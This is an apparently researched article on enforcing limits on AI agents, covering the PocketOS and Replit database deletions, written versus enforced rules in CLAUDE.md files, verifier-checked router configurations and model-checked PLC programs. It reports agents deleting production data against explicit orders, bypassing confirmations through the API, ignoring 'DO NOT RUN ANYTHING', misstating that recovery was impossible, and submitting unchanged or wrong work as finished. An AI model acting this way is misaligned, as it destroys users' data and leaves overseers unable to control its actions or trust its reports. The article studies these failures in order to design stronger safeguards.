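The objection is probably right about a plain yes-or-no question. Railway's command-line program asks for confirmation before it deletes a volume, but its documentation lists a `--yes` option that skips the question, and an agent can type that option as easily as the volume's name.

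The objection is weaker if the prompt contains new information. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would take an irreversible step after learning that other things depended on the target. When nothing depended on it, 27 of 31 agents went ahead in at least 80% of runs. When the tool's output showed that something depended on it, 15 of those 27 went ahead in at most 25% of runs. Giving only the number of dependent items stopped agents about as often as listing them. If Railway had replied that a live service was using the volume, the PocketOS agent might have stopped. But the other 12 agents went ahead more often, so such a warning is too unreliable to be the only protection for a company's database.

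The objection doesn't apply if the agent can't supply the confirmation. Crane asked for this kind of confirmation, suggesting a text message or an email. Railway's command-line program accepts a two-factor code when deleting a volume, and an agent can't make up a code that is on someone's phone. The program also won't let an AI agent delete a single file from a volume and requires a person to do it. But that restriction is part of the command-line program, and the PocketOS agent had sent its request straight to the API. The service that does the deleting has to enforce the confirmation, or an agent can bypass it.

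A person can also approve a request without reading it, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. But those testers saw dozens of prompts, and a company seldom deletes a production volume, so a message about deleting one would stand out more.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It estimates that 90% of the tools able to do irreversible damage have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). An estimated 70% of these tools have no label marking them as destructive, which the agent's software could use to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

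### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had explicitly ordered the freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the deletion and an apology from Replit's chief executive.

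The order was also in `replit.md`, a file of instructions for the agent. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes a later message in which the agent cited the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Hackaday also reported that Replit could not restore the data. The agent had told Lemkin the same thing, but Lemkin tried the rollback and it recovered the data.

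Lemkin's freeze was a sentence in the model's input. It made some continuations less likely but left the agent able to write to the database. An enforced freeze would have removed its write access until a person restored it, so the same database command would have failed.

flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who responded by promising a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Replit also said it would separate development databases from production ones. A planning mode works only if the software enforces its limits correctly. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor's planning mode enforced its limits.

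| | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | No destructive Git commands unless the user asks | No changes without explicit permission |
| What the agent could still do | Delete any volume in the account | Write to the production database |
| Enforced limit that would have stopped it | A token that can't delete volumes | Read-only access during the freeze |

Another weakness of the PocketOS rule is that the sentence the agent quoted after the deletion covers only Git commands, such as a forced push. A person would understand that deleting a database is worse, but a program that enforced the sentence literally would have blocked a forced push and allowed `volumeDelete`. Enforcement therefore helps only if someone has thought of the right operation. Limiting what a token can do is safer because it also blocks operations that nobody thought to list.

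Written rules still affect what agents do. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites an experiment in which deleting one sentence about the permitted scope raised the share of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. Such a sentence is worth writing, but the agents at PocketOS and Replit both had written rules, and a single failure can destroy a production database.

### How many written rules could be enforced

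Yan's study measures how often Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce the security rules developers write for it. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and developers configure its built-in controls, such as deny rules and sandbox settings, separately. On 14 August 2026 Yan searched GitHub for these files and selected 481 public ones. A program extracted 4,661 lines or sentences that contained words such as "never" or "must". A language model then judged whether each was a security rule and, if so, whether a built-in control could enforce all of it without extra code.

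A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. The built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because they can match commands and file paths but can't recognise a secret inside a file. They also can't enforce a rule to run `npm publish` only for a release, because a deny rule would block the command every time and no built-in control can tell whether a release is under way.

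The model classified 870 of the passages as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's answers or each other's, and settled their disagreements afterwards. Based on their labels, the estimated share is 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

The model made two errors that both pushed its figure up. Only 35% of the matches it reported were real by the human labels, so the 144 shrink to about 50. It missed no real matches, but it did miss about a third of the security rules. Correcting for those, and for the passages it wrongly counted as security rules, raises the total from 870 to about 1,157:

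$$\frac{144 \times 0.350}{870 \times 0.894 / 0.672} \approx \frac{50}{1157} \approx 4.4\%$$

Here 0.894 is the share of the model's security rules that the practitioners accepted, and 0.672 is the share of the real rules that it found. Most false matches occurred because the model relied on a command or path that a deny rule could block and did not account for the rest of the rule. It was also instructed to count uncertain cases as matches.

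The result depends on how closely a control has to match a rule. One practitioner, who accepted partial matches, got 14.3%. Partial matches can be useful, since making Claude Code ask before every `npm publish` would take very little of a developer's time. But a developer who wants to know whether a control will enforce the whole rule needs the figure that excludes partial matches.

The sample wasn't random because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, ranked by relevance. Of the repositories with security rules, 58% had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The word search also missed about a third of the security rules in a set of 50 files that a practitioner read in full. On a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the same model reported matches for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked those labels, and they probably contain the same kind of error.

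A rule without a built-in control may still be protected, because developers can add their own checks, such as a scanner that rejects any commit containing secrets. Readers can't tell from the file which rules have such protection. The model found matches for 23% of the rules that began with "never" and 19% of those with "do not", so emphatic wording doesn't show whether anything enforces a rule. Yan suggests that coding agents label each written rule as either backed by a control or advice.

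## Router configurations checked by a network verifier

Programs can check rules about where traffic may go in a network, unlike most of the rules that developers write in a CLAUDE.md file. Researchers have built programs called network verifiers, which use the routers' configurations to work out where traffic can go. Batfish, a widely used verifier, can test a configuration written by a language model before anyone loads it onto a router.

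### A valid configuration that sends traffic the wrong way

A router forwards each packet according to a table of routes, which it builds largely from its neighbours' announcements. Announcing a route is an offer to carry traffic to the route's destination. On the internet, networks exchange these announcements through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router's configuration is a text file that lists, among other things, its neighbours, the routes it accepts from them and the routes it announces to them.

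Suppose a company buys internet access from two providers, North and South. It wants to exchange its own traffic with both, but not to carry traffic between them, which would fill its lines with other people's data. Engineers call this a no-transit policy. One way to implement it uses communities, which are tags that a router attaches to routes:

| Where the rule applies | Rule |
|---|---|
| Routes arriving from North | Add the tag 100:1 |
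| Routes arriving from South | Add the tag 100:2 |
| Routes leaving for North | Drop those tagged 100:2 and announce the rest |
| Routes leaving for South | Drop those tagged 100:1 and announce the rest |

If a model swaps the tags in the last two rows, the file is still valid, so a grammar constraint would allow it. The company's own traffic still reaches both providers, so a quick connection test passes. But the router now announces South's routes to North, and North may start sending traffic for South's customers through the company's network.

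Engineers also make such mistakes without a model's help. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes how the internet company Cloudflare announced other networks' routes from its Miami data centre for 25 minutes. Cloudflare wanted Miami to stop announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá, so an automated change deleted the lines that named them. Those lines had limited which routes the filters for outgoing routes accepted. Without them, the filters accepted every internal route, including routes learned from other networks. For example, the router offered the provider Lumen a path to Meta. At the peak, the router discarded about 12 gigabits of unwanted traffic per second.

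Cloudflare's planned fixes include a rule, like those in the last two rows of the table, that rejects any route that came from a provider or peer. Cloudflare also plans to check automatically for empty or faulty filter terms before a change goes live.

### Drafting, checking and correcting

*What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop that many later systems resemble. The model drafts a configuration, verifiers check it for faults, and a short script turns each fault into an English sentence, which becomes the next prompt. The loop continues until the verifiers find no faults or the attempts run out, and then a person takes over. The researchers tried this with GPT-4 in February and March 2023. They had no access to its API, so they pasted the automatic prompts into ChatGPT by hand.

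The first task was to translate a configuration from Cisco's format into that of another manufacturer, Juniper. Batfish checked the syntax, and Campion compared the translation's behaviour with the original's. The second task was to configure six routers with a no-transit policy, with a customer attached to the central router and an internet provider to each of the other five. For this task, Batfish checked the syntax and the filters, and the researchers' own script compared each file with the network plan.

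| Kind of error | Example | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A range of addresses in a form that Juniper routers don't accept | Batfish |
| Missing part | A neighbour without its filter for incoming routes | Campion |
| Wrong value | A link cost of 0 instead of 1 | Campion |
| Conflict with the network plan | The address 2.0.0.2 instead of 2.0.0.1 | The researchers' script |
| Wrong behaviour | A filter that accepts routes it should drop | Campion or Batfish |

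One run of the translation task took 20 automatic corrections and 2 human ones to produce a configuration that passed every check. A run of the no-transit task took 12 automatic and 2 human corrections. Mondal and colleagues call the ratio of automatic to human corrections "leverage", which was 10 in the first run and 6 in the second.

These results come from single runs, and the ratio counts every automatic correction as one that a person would otherwise have written. The ratio is also a poor measure of the model's quality, because a model that made fewer mistakes would need fewer automatic corrections and could score lower. GPT-4 sometimes introduced a new fault while fixing another, or brought back one it had already fixed, so the verifiers had to recheck the whole configuration after each correction.

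### Why the correction has to name the faulty part

The researchers first gave GPT-4 the whole no-transit policy at once. When a draft failed, the feedback was an example of a packet that broke the policy, and GPT-4 kept switching between wrong strategies. Such a packet crosses several routers, and a filter on any of them might have stopped it, so the example shows that the policy has failed but doesn't show which filter to change.

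The researchers then split the policy into individual rules for tagging and dropping routes, like those in the table, and had Batfish check each filter separately. The corrections now named the faulty filter and the tag it had wrongly let through, and they worked better. Once every filter had passed, Batfish simulated the whole network to confirm that the rules together implemented the policy. A newer system, *TopoEdge* (2026), similarly responds to a failed test with small edits that name the affected devices and configuration blocks, and leaves the rest unchanged.

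GPT-4 did not always correct a faulty filter when told which one it was. Suppose the company adds a third provider, West, whose routes get the tag 100:3. The filter for routes sent to North should now drop routes tagged 100:2 or 100:3. In the five-provider version of this task, GPT-4 put all the tags into a single rule, which drops only routes that carry all of them. Each route carries only the tag of the provider it came from, so the filter drops nothing.

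Batfish produced an example of a route that the filter wrongly let through, but GPT-4 still couldn't correct the filter. The example didn't show the cause of the error, which was that GPT-4 had combined the conditions incorrectly for Cisco's format. A person had to tell it to give each tag its own rule.

### Whether the early error rates still hold

GPT-4 later did much better on smaller tasks. In *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis*, Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues (2025) had it write one rule at a time, with worked examples in the prompt. It got every rule right on the first attempt in a network of three routers with 14 filters. The test was small, but it suggests that some of the 2023 errors came from asking for too much at once.

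Other systems still depended heavily on the checking loop in 2025. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025), only a third of the configurations for one type of data-centre network had valid syntax at first. Using a verifier's feedback, the system repaired 87.5% of the syntax errors within five rounds. Of the configurations that passed, 76.9% could be deployed without errors. The rest had faults such as inconsistent addresses or missing rules to block traffic.

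A larger test from August 2026 shows how much the results depend on the model. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 tasks on emulated routers, which run the manufacturers' router software on ordinary computers. An agent could read and change configurations and run diagnostic commands for up to 20 turns. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. The first three columns of figures below are for models with reasoning mode switched off.

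| Model | Actions rejected | Tests passed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 45.5% | 33.7% | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.0% | 65.6% | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.7% | 91.4% | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.0% | 96.1% | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The strongest model in the study wrote almost no invalid commands, which were common in GPT-4's drafts. It still failed about one task in seven, mostly by running out of turns, and in 3.3% of runs it submitted a wrong configuration as finished. It did worse with reasoning because it sometimes sent several actions in one turn, which the test didn't allow, and after seeing the error message submitted the task without having changed anything. The study didn't include models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

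Repairing a large network is harder than configuring a small one. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built Cornetto, a benchmark of 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 routers. Each network has one to eight kinds of fault, which on average affect only 0.44% of the configuration lines. The model receives the configurations and a list of the requirements the network violates, and must propose a repair without testing it.

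GPT-5.2 did best of the nine models, but it fully repaired only 25.5% of the networks. Claude Opus 4.5 fully repaired 24.3%. It restored fewer of the violated requirements than GPT-5.2 but also broke fewer that had been working. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, tested agents on the same benchmark and let some of them call Batfish while they worked. In this table, the fix score is the share of all violated requirements, old and new, that the agent restored. New damage is the share that the agent caused.

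| | Fix score without Batfish | Fix score with Batfish | New damage without Batfish | New damage with Batfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45.2% | 40.8% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 18.6% | 20.0% | 5.6% | 2.9% |

Access to the verifier prevented damage more reliably than it improved repairs. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made GPT-5 mini more conservative in its edits. The test also favoured agents with the verifier, because they could check their work against the same requirements that the benchmark used for scoring, and companies seldom have such a complete list of requirements.

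A second language model can replace the verifier, but its approval does not prove that a configuration is correct. In *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (2026), adding a checking model improved the configurations of non-reasoning models enough to match those of a reasoning model without a checker. However, a language model also scored the results, and the checker introduced some errors.

Operators mostly use these systems to assist engineers. Protogeros and colleagues list assistants at ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta, and consider current models best suited to work under human supervision. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), 105 engineers used a chatbot that could run commands on network devices while they built and operated a 21-rack network for an exhibition. Of their ratings, 68.1% were positive, which measures how helpful they found the answers, not how many were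 correct.

### What a verifier's approval depends on

A verifier can cover all possible packets or routes, while a test tries only a few. For the company with two providers, Batfish would search for any route tagged 100:2 that the filter towards North accepts. Finding none would prove that the filter rejects all such routes in Batfish's mathematical model of the router. The proof holds for the real router only if it behaves like the model.

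Experts write these models by hand, and many are incomplete. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that the tools didn't support features their networks need. Mondal and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025, when Batfish couldn't read the configurations of some manufacturers' devices in a large cloud network.

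Router software can also depart from the published standards. One standard sets the order in which a router compares two tie-breaking values when routes are otherwise equally good. The routing software FRRouting compares them in the opposite order, so a verifier that followed the standard could predict the wrong path. Hè and Apostolaki warn in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) that an error in the part of a verifier that reads configurations becomes a silent error in every answer.

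Both papers propose having a language model write the verifier's rules and testing those rules against evidence. Protogeros and colleagues had a coding agent add three missing features to a verifier. The agent revised its code whenever the verifier disagreed with a reference, which was Batfish for two features and emulated routers for the third. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the coding agent, the verifier never reached full agreement on any feature. With Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, all six runs reached it, at a cost of $19 to $42 each. During development, a second agent invented test cases that exposed errors in versions that had passed every earlier test, so full agreement doesn't rule out errors in untested cases.

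In Hè and Apostolaki's system, a model wrote 121 of the 128 rules describing an emulated network of 515 devices, and a second program searched for evidence against each rule. The finished rules matched 97.4% of the behaviour held back for testing, compared with 41% without the second program. The second program also caught 48 of 50 rules that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

Network size also limits verification. In *RoutingBench*, Ding, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran Batfish on a server with a terabyte of memory. It took more than four hours to trace a single flow of traffic in a network of 6,000 routers and ran out of memory at 8,000. The largest data centre in the network that the Microsoft researchers describe has 20,000 routers, and configurations there change hourly or daily. Engineers therefore check only some routers and may miss effects elsewhere.

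An agent using GPT-5.4 traced flows correctly in 99.5% of tests with 50,000 routers, in under an hour each, because it read only the configuration lines it needed. In harder tests, with two connected data centres or several changes at once, its accuracy fell from over 90% with dozens of routers to a little over 70% with thousands. Even at 99.5% accuracy, about five in every 1,000 answers would be wrong, and engineers couldn't tell which ones from the answers alone. The agent's answers are not proofs, but they could help engineers decide which routers to verify.

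Approval also covers only the conditions the verifier checked. Cornetto checks each network with its links as they are, so a repair could pass and still fail when a cable breaks and traffic takes another path. Some verifiers can check every combination of link failures, which emulated routers can't do because they show only one situation at a time.

### Requests with two correct answers

Even a perfect model and a perfect verifier can't resolve an ambiguous request. Router filters are ordered lists, and the first rule that matches a route determines what happens to it, so the effect of a new rule depends on its position.

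Mondal and colleagues illustrate this with a filter whose first rule rejects every route that originates in network 32. An engineer asks for a new rule that accepts routes to certain addresses if they carry the tag 300:3. Some routes could meet both conditions:

| Position of the new rule | Route from network 32 with the tag 300:3 |
|---|---|
| First | Accepted |
| Last | Rejected |

Both versions contain exactly the rule the engineer asked for, and the request doesn't specify which version to use. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) lists overlapping rules and conflicting priorities among the most common sources of ambiguity in such requests.

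The researchers' prototype, Clarify, uses Batfish to compare two versions of the filter and find a route that they treat differently. Clarify shows the engineer this route with both outcomes, and the engineer picks one. The researchers use Batfish for the comparison because it has a precise answer, and use the language model only to translate English into rules.

If the new rule overlaps with $n$ existing rules, there are up to $n+1$ positions that behave differently. Each answer rules out about half of them, so the number of questions is at most

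$$\lceil \log_2(n+1) \rceil$$

Twenty overlapping rules would take five questions. The prototype, however, can only choose between the top and bottom of the list, and it can't change or delete existing rules. The three-router test took 17 questions for 14 filters.

Mondal and colleagues also counted how often rules overlap in real networks. They looked at route filters and at access lists, which decide which packets may pass.

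| Network | Kind of list | Number examined | Share with overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud provider | Access lists | 237 | 29% |
| Large cloud provider | Route filters | 800 | 17.5% |
| University campus | Access lists | 11,088 | 37.7% |
| University campus | Route filters | 169 | 1.2% |

The campus figure for access lists counts only overlaps between rules that give opposite results. It falls to about 18.6% without the cases where one rule is simply an exception to another, such as allowing one computer and then blocking everyone else. An overlap makes a request ambiguous only if the new rule touches it, so these figures measure how often ambiguity is possible, not how often engineers make ambiguous requests.

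*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) investigates whether ambiguous requests can also be found by locating places in the configuration where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. This might help when a term means different things to different manufacturers. It seems less suited to overlapping rules, because a model can predict the text of a rule with high certainty even when it is unclear where the engineer wants the rule placed.

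### Who writes the specification

A verifier compares a configuration with a specification, a precise statement of what the network must and must not do. Someone or something has to supply it, and each source has its own gaps:

| Source | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The old configuration | Translation from Cisco to Juniper | Mistakes in the original |
| A healthy version of the network | Cornetto's repair tasks | Anything the network should do differently from now on |
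| An engineer | The no-transit policy | Requirements the engineer forgot |
| A language model | Clarify | Requirements the model misread or left out |

In Clarify, GPT-4 writes both the rule and its specification from the same request, and Batfish checks that they agree. If GPT-4 misreads the request the same way both times, Batfish finds no error. To catch such mistakes, an engineer reads the specification before the check. This is easy for a single rule with a few fields but would be much harder for a whole network. People who approve many specifications in a row may also stop reading them, as Claude Code users do with permission prompts.

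Models can also leave out a requirement. *Bridging Language Models and Formal Methods for Intent-Driven Optical Network Design* (2025) tested 15 requests with vague terms such as "reasonable latency". The system was supposed to flag the vague term, but in two cases the model dropped the whole requirement, and the specification passed as valid. No configuration can violate a requirement that isn't in the specification, so the verifier can't detect the omission. A program could at least list the requirements beside the sentences of the request, so that a person would notice a sentence with no matching requirement.

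A model also drafted the tests in NetConfArena. People reviewed them, and the researchers ran a reference solution on emulated routers to confirm that the tests behaved as intended. This step can expose a test based on a misunderstanding of how a protocol works. But the tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes to other networks.

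Cloudflare's change had the same kind of gap. It was meant to withdraw the Bogotá addresses, and an engineer describing that task would be unlikely to mention that Miami must not offer Lumen a path to Meta. Rules like this apply to every change, so a network's engineers can write them once and have the verifier check them each time, whatever the request includes.

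## Programs for industrial controllers and plans for robots

Rules that apply to every change are also useful in factories, where a wrong instruction can cause damage that restoring a backup can't repair. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are the computers that run pumps, valves and conveyors. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) lists oil pipelines, electric grids and nuclear power plants among the systems that depend on them.

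A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats a cycle, called a scan, as long as the machine is on. In each scan, it reads its sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs, which switch motors, heaters and valves on or off. A scan often takes only a few milliseconds. The program can keep values from one scan to the next, so its behaviour may depend on something that happened hours earlier. Language models usually write PLC programs in Structured Text, which resembles ordinary code more than the other four standard PLC languages do.

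If a faulty program runs a heater in an empty tank, an engineer can reload the old program within minutes, but the heater may already have burned out. Soft delete makes it possible to recover a deleted file, but nothing similar can restore a ruined heater or undo a chemical spill, so checking a program before it reaches the controller matters more than checking changes to files in advance.

### One rule in temporal logic

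Engineers can state such a requirement exactly in temporal logic, a notation for how things may change over time. The rule that the heater is never on while the tank is empty looks like this:

$$G\,\neg(\text{heater} \land \text{empty})$$

$G$ means "at every moment from now on", $\neg$ means "not" and $\land$ means "and". Another operator, $F$, means "at some later moment or now". With it, an engineer can require that whenever the pump is running, it eventually stops:

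$$G(\text{pump} \rightarrow F\,\neg\text{pump})$$

A program breaks the heater rule if the heater is on at any moment while the tank is empty. It breaks the pump rule only by entering a loop in which the pump runs forever, and no finite recording can show this, because the pump might still stop later. Engineers usually need rules of both kinds, since a program that never turns the heater on satisfies the heater rule but is useless.

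Suppose a language model writes this program for a heater with a start button, a stop button and a sensor that reports an empty tank:

`IF start AND NOT empty THEN heater := TRUE; END_IF;`

`IF stop THEN heater := FALSE; END_IF;`

The program looks safe because it checks the tank before turning the heater on. If someone tests it by pressing start with an empty tank, the heater stays off and the test passes.

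A model checker is a program that searches everything a system could do for a violation of a rule. (The "model" in the name is a mathematical description of the system, not a language model.) It starts from the state in which the PLC is switched on, works out every state that one scan can lead to, then every state that a further scan can lead to, and continues until it finds a violation or no new states appear. Here each scan has eight possible combinations of inputs, and the heater is either on or off beforehand, which makes 16 cases. The search finds a violation after two scans:

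| Scan | Start | Stop | Tank | Heater after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressed | Not pressed | Not empty | On |
| 2 | Not pressed | Not pressed | Empty | Still on, which breaks the rule |

The tank drained while the heater was running, and nothing in the program turns the heater off when that happens. Such a sequence, called a counterexample, is much more useful for repairs than just the word "failed", because it shows which situation the programmer forgot. Changing the last line to `IF stop OR empty THEN heater := FALSE; END_IF;` turns the heater off whenever the tank is empty, so the model checker finds no violation and the rule is proved.

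The proof is about the variable `empty`, which holds the sensor's reading. If the sensor sticks, the tank can be empty while the program treats it as full. The proof also covers only the stated rule. If the model had put the two corrected lines in the opposite order, pressing both buttons with a full tank would turn the heater on. The checker would still accept the program, because nobody had written a rule that stop overrides start.

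Real programs have far more cases. Twenty on/off inputs alone give about a million combinations per scan, and timers and counters multiply that number. Symbolic model checkers describe large sets of states with one formula instead of listing them, but they can still fail on big programs. *SemaPLC* (2026) cites work from 2015 that had already applied model checking to industrial-sized PLC programs.

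### LLM4PLC

Fakih and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens, put a model checker in a loop with a language model. Their system works like this:

1. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language, and the language model turns the description into a plan that lists the machine's states and the conditions for moving between them.
2. The model translates the plan into Structured Text.
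3. A compiler called MATIEC checks the syntax. The system passes errors back to the model one at a time, because a single missing semicolon can set off several later error messages.
4. When the program compiles, the model translates the requirements into the input language of nuXmv, a symbolic model checker, which looks for violations.
5. The system sends any violations back to the model for repair. The engineer can also step in with corrections.

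The researchers tried this on a miniature factory with a storage rack, an oven, a sorting line and a gripper. They published part of the program for the storage rack before and after the checks:

| First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|
| `componentHomeSlot: TUPLE OF (INT, INT)` | `componentHomeSlot: ARRAY [1..2] OF INT` |
| `IF xPos < 1950` | `IF xPos < 1900` |
| `IF "RED BTN"` | `IF "RED BTN" AND NOT componentInHand` |

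Structured Text has no tuple type, so a compiler would reject the first line. The other two faulty lines are valid code, so finding them means checking the program against the requirements. In the model's plan, the red button started a movement only if the machine held no component, but the model left that condition out of the program. The corrected and verified program ran on the miniature factory.

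The success rate in LLM4PLC's best-known result, which rose from 47% to 72%, is the share of 40 test files that compiled. Compiling is a weaker test than passing the model checker. The best configuration, a version of Code Llama 34B that the researchers had fine-tuned on Structured Text, reached 72.5% with compiler feedback. Without an example program in the prompt, the ordinary Code Llama models never wrote a file that compiled. With 40 files, the 95% confidence interval around 72.5% runs from about 57% to 84%. Fakih and colleagues give no comparable rate for programs that passed the model checker, so the evidence for that step is the storage-rack program.

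They also asked experts to score programs without telling them which system had written each one. With LLM4PLC, GPT-4's average score for correctness rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. Team members took an average of 12 hours to write the storage-rack program by hand. A standard model took two minutes and a fine-tuned one took six, after 32 hours of setup. The two- and six-minute figures are running times and apparently exclude the engineer's work on the requirements.

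The design's weakest point is that a language model writes both the program and the rules that nuXmv checks it against. Clarify, the router prototype, has the same weakness.

### Programs that compile and still misbehave

Later systems use different combinations of checks. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. AutoPLC repairs programs using error messages from the PLC manufacturers' own compilers. SemaPLC releases a program only after it passes checks on the specification, compilation and behaviour. The reported success rates of these systems are hard to compare because each was tested on its own tasks, with its own definition of success.

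Chen and colleagues therefore built a common benchmark, CycleBench, with 301 tasks. Each task has a hidden reference program and at least one scenario, which is a list of inputs for successive scans. The benchmark runs the model's program and the reference on the same inputs and compares every output after every scan. The researchers tested eight language models with four ways of generating programs. Of the 9,632 results, 84.0% compiled but only 72.1% behaved like the reference throughout. So about one in seven programs that compiled was wrong but would have counted as a success under a measure like LLM4PLC's.

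One of the failures was a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place when a signal arrives. Engineers use these to track items on a conveyor, with one bit for each position. The correct program moves the last bit first, so that it copies each old value before overwriting it. GPT-4o started at the front. It put the new value in the first position, copied that into the second, and so on down the row:

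| Scan | Event | Correct bits | GPT-4o's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all bits | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

On a conveyor, the controller's memory would have listed three occupied positions as empty for two scans. After the reset, the error no longer showed, so a test of only the final outputs would have passed the program. The effect of such a short error depends on the machine. At 10 milliseconds per scan, two wrong scans would make no difference to a slow heater but might release a gripper.

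These errors are common enough to affect how engineers should test. Chen and colleagues took 157 programs that had failed and checked how many a less thorough comparison would have missed. Comparing only the last scan missed 98, and comparing every fifth scan missed between 19 and 44, depending on the starting scan.

The models did much worse on longer programs, even when they compiled. These are the results for asking a model once, with no further checks:

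| Length of the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 lines | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 21–40 lines | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| 41–80 lines | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| More than 80 lines | 72.7% | 48.6% |

In the group with the longest programs, a third of those that compiled behaved incorrectly. The longest reference program in the benchmark has 170 lines of code, which is short for a program that runs a whole production line. But these results are averages over eight models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models probably do better.

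More complex methods did not necessarily help. Asking the model once gave correct behaviour in 74.6% of cases, while the overall average of 72.1% implies that the three more complex methods, which the researchers had adapted to the benchmark, averaged about 71%. However, the benchmark counts a missing program as a failure, even if the system withheld it because it couldn't verify it. In a real plant, withholding an unverified program would usually be better than supplying it.

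The researchers' own method, CycleGen, did improve on asking the model once, reaching 83.3%. It has the model write several candidate programs and repairs those that don't compile. It then picks one by running tests that a model wrote in a separate conversation before the code existed, because a model that has already seen a program may write tests that share the program's mistakes. Generating more than five candidates brought no further improvement, and generating eight used 38.8% more tokens than generating five.

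A pass in CycleBench is weaker evidence than a proof by a model checker. Half the tasks have at most 15 scans of test inputs in total, and in the heater example, a scenario in which the tank never drains would miss the fault. But CycleBench compares all the outputs with those of a working program, so it can detect errors that nobody thought to write a rule against.

Neither method takes its inputs from a real machine. CycleBench plays back a fixed list of inputs, so opening a valve has no effect on the next reading of the tank's level. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects the program to a simulated plant, where its outputs move parts and the sensors respond. The benchmark has 100 tasks in motion control and material handling, which the researchers run under 473 combinations of task and conditions. It scores safety violations separately from task success, because a program can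 deliver every part to the right place and still break a safety rule.

### Cheaper proofs

Proof has always been the strongest of these checks and the most laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found bugs that made a property false, and had to fix them before it could prove the property.

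Language models suit writing proofs because their errors there do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates parts of a proof, since a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is itself a small program that people have verified. A hallucinated proof step therefore only wastes time, unlike a hallucinated package name, which can lead to someone installing malware.

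Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, argues that now that proofs are easy to produce, the bottleneck is writing the specification and choosing which assumptions to make. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 restated an agent toolkit's code in formal languages and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but not that the exercise showed the code to be correct.

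The results for software libraries carry over to PLCs only to a limited extent. Anthropic's proofs include the absence of memory errors, a property that is desirable in almost any program and that experts can define once. But a rule for a tank depends on the particular plant. Someone has to know that the heater burns out when dry, how low the level can safely go and which sensor measures it.

### RoboGuard

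Robots that move around buildings make this harder, because the right rules depend on what is in the room. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used temporal logic to constrain robots driven by language models, building on methods that engineers had already tried on PLCs for industrial robots. But someone usually had to list the constraints by hand for each setting. RoboGuard, the system Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), uses a language model to derive the constraints from general rules.

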